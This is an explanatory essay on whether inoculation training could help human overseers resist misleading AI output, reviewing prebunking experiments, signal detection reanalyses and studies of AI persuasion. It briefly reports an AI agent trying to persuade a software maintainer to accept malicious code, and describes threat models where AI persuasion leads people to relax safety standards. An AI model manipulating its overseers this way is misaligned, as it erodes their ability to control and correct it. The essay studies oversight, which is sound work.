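# Can human overseers be inoculated against persuasion by AI systems?

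## Inoculation, prebunking and the job of an AI overseer

Psychological inoculation builds resistance to persuasion in advance. The person first gets a warning that someone will try to change their mind, then sees a weakened version of the argument with a reply to it. The name comes from vaccination, in which a harmless dose makes a later infection less dangerous. The social psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. In recent years researchers have mostly used it against misinformation, where it is called prebunking because it comes before the false claim, while debunking comes after.

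Nearly all the recent research concerns members of the public reading news or scrolling through social media. A newer proposal would give similar training to overseers of AI systems, meaning people who accept, reject, grade or act on a system's output and whose job includes catching its errors. The results may not carry over to overseers, because their task differs from a news reader's in several important ways.

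### What overseers decide

Overseers do different jobs. A rater marks the better of two answers from a language model, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones raters prefer. A code reviewer decides whether to accept a software change written by an AI agent or send it back for more work. A clinician who sees an AI system's suggested diagnosis has to treat the patient whether or not they accept it. In another kind of oversight, so far used mostly in research, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who could not answer it unaided picks the winner.

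Many of these decisions have more than two outcomes. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), a proposal for teaching ordinary users of AI, lists three: accepting an output, verifying it independently and escalating it to a human expert. Verification takes time, so an overseer who verifies everything loses much of the benefit of having the AI system.

Some of the decisions concern the control of AI itself, such as what permissions an agent gets, whether to use a monitoring system and how much priority to give a safety research programme. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) distinguish questions with a definite answer, such as whether an experiment contains a bug, from questions of attitude, such as whether a line of research is promising. A research director can have someone rerun the experiment and look for the bug, but has no such check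 on whether the research is promising. Months of conversation with an AI system could shift the director's view of it without any single exchange looking odd.

According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent under test tried in July 2026 to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Safety researchers had already proposed teaching staff to recognise manipulation, and Levy and colleagues list such training as a possible safeguard.

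Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, is any communication that changes what a person believes or decides, including good evidence. Manipulation does this by hiding a relevant fact, creating a false impression, or exploiting fear or haste so that the person never properly weighs the reasons. Writers on AI safety do not always distinguish the two; Levy and colleagues use "persuasion" only for communication that misleads or manipulates. The distinction matters for an overseer because some persuasion should succeed. If a code reviewer objects to a change and then hears a correct explanation of why it is safe, the reviewer should drop the objection. Training that made the reviewer immune to all persuasion would make the reviewer worse at the job.

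A statement can also be manipulative without being false. van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, give the example of a newspaper headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The death and its timing were correct, but at that point no evidence showed that the vaccine was the cause. Their definition of misinformation therefore covers anything false or otherwise misleading, whatever its source intended. This definition suits AI output well because a reviewer can apply it without first settling whether language models have intentions.

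Overseers can make mistakes even without persuasion, by accepting a machine's answer without checking it enough. Researchers call this over-reliance, or automation bias. A lesson about manipulative tactics would not obviously reduce it.

### McGuire's experiments

McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments. If so, beliefs that nobody questions should be the most fragile, because the people who hold them feel sure and have never had to defend them. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no defences against the first serious infection.

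The experiment in that paper used four health truisms, including that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and see a doctor once a year. The 168 students, all from an introductory psychology course at the University of Illinois, thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. They read passages of about 600 words, underlining the crucial clause in each paragraph. McGuire added the underlining both to disguise the purpose of the passages and to make sure that students read them.

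A passage could defend a truism in two ways. The supportive defence gave two arguments for it, for instance that yearly visits to the doctor catch illnesses early. The refutational defence gave two arguments against it, for instance that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities, and then answered them. The attack was a passage in which "modern research" was beginning to show that the truism was mistaken, with two counterarguments worked out in detail. These were the same arguments that the defence had refuted for some students, and new ones for others. At the end, the students marked their belief in the truism on a 15-point scale.

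Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44 on that scale. The table shows the averages for students who read the attack. Those who also read a defence read it first.

| Defence read before the attack | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | (does not apply) | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

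Without any defence, belief after the attack fell to 9.94, so the supportive defence achieved very little. Refutation kept belief close to its starting level, but only when the attack repeated arguments that students had already seen answered. When the attack brought new arguments, refutation alone gave no protection, and students needed both defences.

McGuire also found that students who read only supporting arguments, and whose beliefs were not then attacked, scored 13.48, clearly above students who had read nothing. This defence strengthened belief the most on the day but gave almost no protection against later attacks, so how participants feel at the end of a training course may be a poor measure of how well it protects them.

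The failure against new arguments puzzled McGuire, because two of his earlier studies had found good protection against them. Those studies had left two days or a week between defence and attack, while this one fitted both into a single session. McGuire suggested that a refutation alerts people to a weakness in their position, and that they then need time to find supporting arguments of their own. If so, a reviewer who trains in the morning might be no better prepared for an unfamiliar argument that afternoon, but might be a week later.

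The basic result has held up reasonably well. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire and Papageorgis's first inoculation experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. The students read essays on two truisms, the value of antibiotics and of investment in education, and faced an attack on these beliefs two to seven days later. Belief dropped by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those given a supportive defence and 2.22 among those given no treatment. Because the inoculated students started slightly lower, they ended only 0.6 points above the untreated students, at 11.51 compared with 10.91. For antibiotics alone, the difference between inoculation and no treatment could have been due to chance.

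It is unclear how much of this applies to an overseer. McGuire doubted that the findings would extend to controversial subjects, where people already know that their beliefs are open to attack and may look for support unprompted. He also pointed out that he had tested one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding text that students had to read, and thought it risky to generalise to pressure from friends or from an authority figure in the room. An AI system also differs from a printed text because it can reply to the overseer.

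Truisms have also become scarcer. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original truisms on 56 students, none of the truisms reached the required average of 13 out of 15. Overseers seem even less likely to hold unquestioned beliefs about an AI system, since their job is to check it.

A deeper problem is that McGuire counted students' holding on to a belief as success, whether or not the belief was correct. One of the four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis. Doctors no longer recommend this for healthy people, yet a student who resisted the attack on it counted as a success. So even the founding experiments measured resistance rather than good judgement, which is what an overseer needs.

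### Threat, refutation and practice

Researchers usually explain inoculation by two ingredients, threat and advance refutation. Threat here means realising that one of your beliefs could be successfully attacked. An explicit warning can produce it, and so can seeing counterarguments, which is how McGuire's students came to feel it. Threat motivates people to prepare, and advance refutation supplies them with the objection and a worked answer. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* adds that the worked answers let people practise defending their position, so they can argue back when a real challenge comes.

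There is stronger evidence for inoculation as a whole than for its separate parts. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports that an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) could not establish that more threat produces more resistance, as would be expected if threat motivates people to resist. This may be because there was too little data. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* instead treats threat as a threshold, meaning that a treatment needs enough threat to trigger people's defences, but more does not necessarily help. If that is right, an employer gains little by telling its reviewers increasingly alarming stories about AI.

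In the first experiment, some students wrote out material themselves while others only read it, and according to Fransen and colleagues, the two versions had the same effect. The idea that people learn more by producing the arguments themselves has still remained attractive, and it shaped the best-known prebunking game.

Another difficulty is that inoculation in McGuire's sense protects a position the person already holds, and someone reviewing a piece of work may not have one. The theory fits one scenario in Levy and colleagues' paper, in which a chief executive relaxes safety standards under pressure. The executive has a position, and colleagues could rehearse the likely arguments against it. In another scenario, an engineer merges code that contains a vulnerability. The engineer began with no opinion on that code for inoculation to protect.

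Komissarov sees the same difference. On this view, AI users need a new skill, which is to trust each output as far as it deserves, but inoculation theory has not been empirically tested for this purpose. Komissarov also compares McGuire's supportive defence to telling students that AI systems make things up, and expects the latter to work as poorly. The comparison seems loose, because a supportive defence reassured people that they were right, whereas a lecture on AI errors is closer to a warning without the refutation.

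### From particular claims to techniques

McGuire's method is issue-based, meaning it refutes particular arguments about a particular subject. This suits a vaccination campaign, where the same few claims keep returning, but it suits code review badly, because nobody can predict the specific wrong claims an AI system will make about future software.

Technique-based inoculation teaches people a manipulation tactic, such as the false choice between two options, in the hope that they will spot it in any subject. Its supporters point out that the trainer doesn't have to know what claims people will encounter, or even decide which claims are true. Fransen and colleagues object that this is a different process under the same name. McGuire's treatment strengthened people's existing beliefs, while technique training helps them notice that a message is manipulative, and people can notice manipulation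 and still be influenced by it.

*Bad News*, a free online game, is one of the best-known examples. The player starts as an anonymous internet user and builds a fake news empire, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. The game teaches six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, dividing groups against each other, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. It applies McGuire's idea of active practice by having the player make the misinformation.

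Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, tested the game against *Tetris* with 196 people. Participants rated the reliability of 18 invented Twitter posts on a seven-point scale, played one of the games for about 15 minutes and rated the posts again. Ratings fell by 0.45 points among *Bad News* players and by 0.09 among *Tetris* players, a difference of 0.60 standard deviations (d = 0.60). *Bad News* players also grew more confident in their ratings, but only if their ratings had moved in the right direction.

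However, all 18 posts were misleading, so a player who had learned to distrust every post would have scored as well as one who had learned to tell good posts from bad. Researchers still dispute which of the two the game teaches. Some extra distrust may do little harm in a news reader, but it would lead a code reviewer to repeatedly reject sound work.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test, using five videos of about a minute and a half. Each covers one tactic: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent argument, false dichotomies, scapegoating or personal attacks. The videos open with a warning, explain why the tactic misleads and show it in a harmless, often funny example. One uses a clip from the cartoon series *Family Guy*.

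In six randomised experiments with a total of 6,464 participants, people watched either an inoculation video or an unrelated one and then judged ten social media posts. Each post appeared at random in either a manipulative or a neutral version. The researchers could then measure the difference between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, which general distrust alone should not widen.

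In the first five experiments, one for each video, viewers became better at recognising the tactic, with effects from d = 0.28 for scapegoating to 0.68 for false dichotomies. Their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones improved less, by 0.10 to 0.32, and the scapegoating video's effect on this measure could have been due to chance. The second measure is closer to an overseer's work, because a rater has to grade a misleading answer lower as well as recognise the fallacy in it.

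Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube. Around 967,000 people watched one of them. Within 24 hours, a random 30% of the viewers saw a single quiz question, which asked them to identify the manipulation technique in a headline from four possible answers. One headline offered a choice between improving the education system and dealing with street crime. A matched group of users who had not seen the videos answered the same questions, and the two groups gave 22,632 responses in total.

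Viewers of the videos did slightly better. The overall effect was h = 0.09, where h is a standardised difference between two proportions. If about half the answers are right to begin with, that is an improvement of between four and five percentage points. The researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the overall result fell just short. The false-dichotomy video exceeded this threshold with an effect of 0.13, but the emotional-language video, at 0.05, did not.

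A later study found a much larger gain. van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, showed Instagram users in the United Kingdom a 19-second video about emotional manipulation. In a quiz afterward, 60% of viewers picked the right answer, against 38% of a comparison group. But the quiz had one question with two options, only about 1% of the people who saw it replied, and the researchers could not assign users to groups purely at random. They also counted only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, who may have been more interested than other users. The YouTube figure is the safer guide to a short video's effect outside the laboratory, though that quiz tested only whether people could label a tactic they had learned about within the previous day.

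### The case for inoculating overseers

"Inoculation prompting" shares the name but is a different technique, used to train language models. The training prompt openly requests an unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks for it.

Inoculation is appealing for human overseers because it is cheap and quick and requires no access to the AI system's internals. But the evidence comes from people who read a few short items on familiar subjects soon after training. To conclude that inoculation would help a reviewer catch misleading AI output at work, we would have to accept six further claims.

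1. Inoculation improves discrimination, which is the ability to tell misleading output from sound output. If it only makes overseers more suspicious, they will catch more bad output and reject more good output along with it.
2. Misleading AI output uses tactics that people can learn to recognise. A calm, well-organised answer with one wrong number in it may contain no tactic to spot.
3. Protection spreads from the tactics in the training to tactics that were missing from it. Trainers cannot foresee everything that a new model will produce, and McGuire's refutations did nothing against new arguments on the same day.
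4. Protection holds in live conversation, where the system can answer an objection, drop a failed argument and try another.
5. Protection lasts. Inoculation effects tend to fade, and an overseer may go through weeks of sound output before the item that matters.
6. Inoculation works for people with expertise. Most participants so far have been students or members of the public, while a clinician or a senior engineer brings knowledge that could make the training more effective or leave it with little to add.

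## Better judgement or more suspicion

Inoculation could make reviewers reject more misleading output by helping them tell it apart from sound output, or only by making them more suspicious of everything. Psychologists distinguish these two effects using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reported every blip on the screen would never miss an aircraft, but would also raise false alarms over flocks of birds.

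### Discrimination and threshold

The theory assumes that each output leaves a reviewer with some impression of how misleading it is. Misleading outputs seem more misleading on average than good ones, but the two groups overlap because some good outputs look odd and some misleading ones look fine. The reviewer sets a cut-off and rejects everything above it.

Nobody can observe these impressions, but two proportions are enough to estimate where they lie. The hit rate is the share of misleading outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then:

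d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that sound and misleading outputs make on a reviewer, in standard deviations. A reviewer who rejects both at the same rate has a d′ of zero. The response threshold, c, is the position of the reviewer's cut-off for rejecting an output, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A reviewer with a lower c is more suspicious and needs less evidence to reject an output.

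In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are misleading. Before training, a reviewer rejects 60% of the misleading outputs and 20% of the sound ones. The table compares this reviewer with one whom training has only made more suspicious and one whose d′ has risen by 0.3 while the threshold stayed the same.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Misleading outputs caught (of 50) | Sound outputs wrongly rejected (of 950) |
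|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 30 | 190 |
| More suspicious | 75% | 34% | 1.10 | −0.13 | 37.5 | 320 |
| Better discrimination | 66% | 16% | 1.40 | 0.29 | 33 | 153 |

The suspicious reviewer catches the most misleading outputs, but wrongly rejects about 17 more sound outputs for each extra misleading one caught. Only about one in ten of the outputs this reviewer rejects is misleading, compared with one in seven before training. The reviewer with better discrimination catches three more misleading outputs than before training and wrongly rejects 37 fewer sound ones. An employer who counted only the misleading outputs caught would still prefer the training that produced the suspicious reviewer.

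Extra suspicion can still be useful where a missed error would do serious harm. But people have some control over their own threshold, so an employer could probably get the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter. An inoculation course is therefore worth running only if it raises d′.

Only one output in twenty is misleading in this example, whereas false items have often outnumbered true ones in misinformation experiments. If six of eight headlines are false, a person who distrusts all eight gets six right.

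### The games reanalysed

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied signal detection theory to five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. In those studies, participants rated news items on a scale before and after playing, and the original researchers compared the average ratings.

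Ratings on a scale allow a more flexible analysis than d′, which assumes that both groups of impressions follow normal curves of equal width. The analyst treats each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off and plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve measures discrimination. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 if the person rated every true item above every false one.

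Where the true and false items were comparable, neither game improved discrimination. Players became more likely to call any item false, including the true ones. Researchers in this field usually count a hit when someone accepts a true item, whereas here a hit means calling a false item false. The difference leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so "more conservative" responding in their papers means more suspicion.

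*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reports each change in standard deviations (Cohen's d, not d′). In the experiment by Basol and colleagues, *Bad News* players became more suspicious by 0.47, while their discrimination rose by 0.09, which could have been chance. The difference was larger in an experiment with 118 people from *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020), where suspicion rose by 1.40 and discrimination by 0.12, which could also have been chance. However, the control group in that experiment also became more suspicious, by 0.55, so part of the change seems to come from rating the same items twice.

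A reanalysis is limited to the items the original researchers chose. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports new data from 353 participants. Four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the experiment of Basol and colleagues. The original experiment included three true tweets and 18 misleading ones, but its analysis concentrated on the misleading ones. The students used eight true tweets and 24 false ones, and planned from the start to analyse both.

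Among *Bad News* players, belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, so the original finding held up well, but belief in the true tweets also fell, by 0.51. In one of the four teams, belief fell slightly more for false tweets than for true ones, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. Across all four, players' ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change, and the data were about eight times more probable if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had an effect.

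The warning at the start of an inoculation may be partly responsible. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an earlier experiment in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

Other ways of fighting misinformation can have the same side effect. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States, fact-checks that emphasised who had made a false claim lowered accuracy ratings by 0.35 points for false claims and 0.11 for true ones. Most of the other messages also made Americans and Poles more sceptical of true claims, though none had a significant effect in Hong Kong. Only the American fact-checks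 widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims, and one style of news coverage narrowed it in Poland. When the researchers retested the American participants a week later, all the effects had gone.

Hoes and colleagues did not test inoculation, and they used ordinary regression instead of signal detection theory. Their results make it more plausible that lessons about misinformation cause general distrust, but do not show whether inoculation does.

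### The reply and the objections to it

In October 2025, supporters of inoculation responded with a much larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. The team included Sander van der Linden, who had helped develop *Bad News*. The researchers found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, and neither made them more suspicious overall.

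The two sides may be closer on discrimination than they look. Seabrooke and colleagues list the *Bad News* experiments published up to 2022, and in every one, players' discrimination rose after the game, by between 0.02 and 0.20 standard deviations. Most of these changes were too small to tell apart from chance. Pooling enough experiments can make a small gain statistically clear, though the gain would still be small. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain away, because Graham and colleagues found more suspicion among *Bad News* players even when compared with people who had played *Tetris*.

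In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford objects that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group, so they could share a flaw that more data of the same kind would not fix. For instance, if the false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, participants could learn to pass the tests without getting better at judging real news. The 33 experiments would then be worth little more than one. Stafford does not know of any such flaw, and found the analysis strong enough to move back towards thinking that inoculation works. Stafford also counts the study by Hoes and colleagues as independent evidence against inoculation, which is a mistake for the reasons above.

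The critics are also a small group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham produced both the 2023 reanalysis and, with Seabrooke, the 2025 experiment, so tests by other groups are more valuable. The Canadian students' results were discouraging, and so were those of Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. They recruited 6,816 people and tested six short inoculation texts, such as a reminder of how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants then read 20 real pieces of climate disinformation from Twitter, and later sorted true climate statements from false ones.

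Five of the six texts made people report more motivation to resist persuasion. Yet the texts gave almost no protection on any measure, including the task of telling true from false. A paragraph of text is a weaker treatment than a 15-minute game, so this result doesn't show that the games fail.

Other attempts to pool the evidence have not settled the question. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies, of which 31 measured belief in misinformation and only 12 measured how well people told it from real information. It found that inoculation improved discernment overall. But Seabrooke and colleagues point out that, in the studies it shares with the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered belief in real news.

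*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools 30 experiments with 30,530 people and reaches the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues: inoculation, like media literacy training, made people stricter without improving discrimination. However, most of its evidence is about other treatments. Only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation, and 2,711 in an extended version, compared with several thousand who had received media literacy training. The paper also reports that paying people for correct answers improved their discrimination without changing their threshold, which may interest anyone who employs reviewers.

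In December 2025, Seabrooke and colleagues added a new experiment on *Bad News*. It dealt with the most striking exception in the earlier reanalysis, an Indian study by Iyengar and colleagues. In that study, 1,002 people rated one set of Indian headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and their discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But everyone saw the two sets in the same order, so if the second set was easier, scores would have risen even if the game had taught people nothing.

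Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality, about half of whom saw the sets in reverse order. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. The data were about ten times more probable if the game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one. Overall, suspicion did not change significantly either.

Oddly, even participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so an easier second set cannot fully explain the Indian result. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of 0.30 reliably but could have missed a much smaller one. It also had no control group.

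### How test items create or hide an effect

The first evaluation of *Bad News*, with about 14,000 players, was the other case in which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found better discrimination, a gain of 0.17 standard deviations. But the test included only two true headlines. Both were about widely reported events, and players rated them close to the top of the scale before playing. The researchers had written the false headlines themselves, so players had more reason to be unsure of those.

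If such a game only makes people more suspicious, they will rate doubtful headlines lower but still believe the ones they know to be true. The gap between their ratings of true and false headlines will grow, which will look like better judgement.

Poorly chosen items can also hide a real gain. If people already rate the true items near the top of the scale, training can't raise those ratings much further. Small sets of items also add a lot of noise. Seabrooke and colleagues kept the Indian study's two true and six false headlines per test and regard this as a major limitation. Each person's discrimination score rests on just 12 comparisons between a true headline and a false one, so one unusually convincing fake could change it considerably.

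The realism of the test also matters. In the series of experiments reported in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, inoculation against emotional manipulation reduced engagement with manipulative posts only when the whole feed consisted of invented, emotionally manipulative posts. It had no such effect when the feed contained real tweets or invented posts that used other tactics. The experiments measured engagement rather than judgement, but this is the kind of artificial success that Stafford worried about.

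Many researchers try to correct for suspicion by subtracting the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that this does not fully work, as the invented reviewer shows. With the same d′ of 1.10, a very trusting reviewer might reject 30% of misleading outputs and 5% of sound ones, a difference of 25 percentage points. If that reviewer becomes more suspicious and rejects 60% and 20%, the difference grows to 40 points, although discrimination has not changed. This slightly weakens the evidence from the video experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues, which measured improvement by a difference of this kind.

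### Recognising a tactic and judging the truth

Another problem is that many of the video experiments do not test whether people can tell true from false. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* describes the same kind of paired posts that Roozenbeek and colleagues used, in which the manipulative and neutral versions of each news story carry the same message.

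This carefully tests whether people notice manipulation, because topic and source cannot affect the result. But a true message is true in both versions, so people who mark down the manipulative one have become better at noticing how a post is written, and may be no better at judging whether to believe it. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports similar successes for 50-second videos, which helped viewers recognise tactics, rate manipulative posts as manipulative and decide what to share.

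If many of the experiments that Simchon and colleagues pooled were of this kind, some of the improvement they found would be in spotting manipulation. That would fit with other groups' failure to find better judgements of truth.

In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested separately how well people identify manipulation and how well they tell true headlines from false ones. In five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real examples of true and false news, and varied whether the headlines contained emotional manipulation. Those who watched an inoculation video about emotional manipulation got better at identifying the tactic, as in earlier work, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

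The researchers then combined the video with an accuracy prompt, a short intervention that gets people to think about whether information is accurate. Neither worked alone, but together they improved judgements of truth. The improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, not from the extra suspicion that critics had found in the game studies. The prompt may have reminded people what they were supposed to be judging, so that they stopped treating emotional language as proof of falsehood. Stephan Lewandowsky co-wrote both this paper and the favourable analysis by Simchon and colleagues, so the two sides of the dispute overlap.

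Recognising a tactic helps with judging truth only if the tactic is more common in false material than in true. Suppose that among the 1,000 AI outputs, 40% of the misleading ones and 10% of the sound ones use some tactic. A reviewer who spots the tactic every time, and rejects every output that uses it, will catch 20 misleading outputs and wrongly reject 95 sound ones. Their d′ is 1.03, slightly below the untrained reviewer's 1.10. It would be 1.80 if only 2% of sound outputs used the tactic, and zero if 40% did.

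Reviewers would weigh the tactic alongside whatever else they know, so these figures measure only how informative it is by itself. But trainers need some idea of how often sound output uses the tactics they plan to teach reviewers to spot. For example, a security tool that finds a serious vulnerability ought to sound urgent, and a reviewer who has learned to distrust urgency might dismiss a correct warning.

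Seabrooke and colleagues see the same weakness in *Bad News*. One of its six techniques is dividing groups against each other, yet research on American newspapers has found highly polarised coverage in reputable titles too. They also point out that the game gives players plenty of practice with misinformation but very little with accurate news, although players need to know what both look like to tell them apart. Their last explanation is that people may judge news mainly by tacit knowledge, in which case teaching them explicit rules might not add much. In one study, participants did better than chance even though they described most of their answers as guesses or intuition.

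If so, practice on mixed examples, with the right answer after each one, might work better than a lesson on tactics. Some evidence supports this, but the gains so far are modest. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, experiments that added feedback exercises to the game found improvements in discrimination of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations.

### What a reviewer could expect

Inoculation would most likely lead reviewers to notice the taught tactics more often. It might also make them slightly better at telling misleading output from sound output, but this is too uncertain to rely on. Even the favourable video experiments by Roozenbeek and colleagues found only small gains of this kind, using posts that the researchers had written to contain the taught tactic.

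Whether extra suspicion would do harm depends partly on how suspicious reviewers already are. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, gathered 303 results from 67 papers on how people judge news. In 203 of them, people made more errors by doubting true news than by believing false news. More suspicion would add to the error these people already make more often. Reviewers of AI output may have the opposite problem if they rely on the AI too heavily and accept too much. A lower threshold for doubting output might then improve their decisions even with no change in d′, though simply telling them to check more carefully might achieve as much.

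The results with accuracy prompts suggest changes to the training. Reviewers' job is already to check accuracy, so it is unclear whether a prompt would help them further, but a course could include one with almost no extra work. It could also mix sound outputs that use the tactic being taught with misleading ones that do not, so that reviewers practise deciding whether an output is right as well as naming the tactic.

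Employers could also run their own test by slipping outputs they already know to be sound or misleading into the review queue, with one set before training and another after. They would need a comparison group without training, and should swap the two sets for half of the reviewers. If the reviewer in the example judged 50 misleading and 50 sound outputs, the estimate of d′ would have a standard error of about 0.27, nearly as large as the gain of 0.3 that the employer hoped to detect. Detecting such a gain reliably would take at least 40 reviewers in each group, each judging 100 outputs before training and another 100 after. Half of the test outputs would also be misleading, compared with one in twenty in the example, and reviewers who noticed this might become more suspicious for that reason alone.

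## How AI output misleads the people who review it

A lesson on manipulation tactics can help reviewers only if misleading AI output uses those tactics. *Bad News* and the inoculation videos teach people to spot tactics such as emotional language and false dichotomies. But in experiments, language models change people's minds mostly by supplying a lot of information, and reviewers sometimes accept a wrong answer that nobody has tried to persuade them of.

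### More claims, delivered faster

AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human.

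The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics themselves, spent about eight hours each on paid research and could win a prize of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points beyond that. In the fourth experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

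The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. When the researchers held some AI systems to the debaters' speed and message length, those systems tied with the coached debaters.

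Slowing the AI cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the average change in opinion very closely (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and were still as persuasive as the slowed AI. The AI systems also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so forceful wording doesn't explain the AI's advantage either, and a lesson on emphatic language would, if anything, have made participants warier of the humans.

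An earlier study by some of the same researchers also linked persuasion to information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. The models were told to use different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

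Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, was accurate in 62% of its claims when instructed to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the settings the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

Yet the false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce more and more claims may run out of true ones.

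In the 2026 experiments, people barely noticed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as accurate ones were.

Reviewers can easily spot a long answer full of facts, but length is a poor warning sign because good technical answers are often like this too. It might still be worth asking an AI system for shorter answers, since a reviewer has a better chance of checking 12 claims than 37.

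### Misleading people with true statements

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

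The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could have been chance. The standard GPT-4o gave similar results. But arguing for the truth produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

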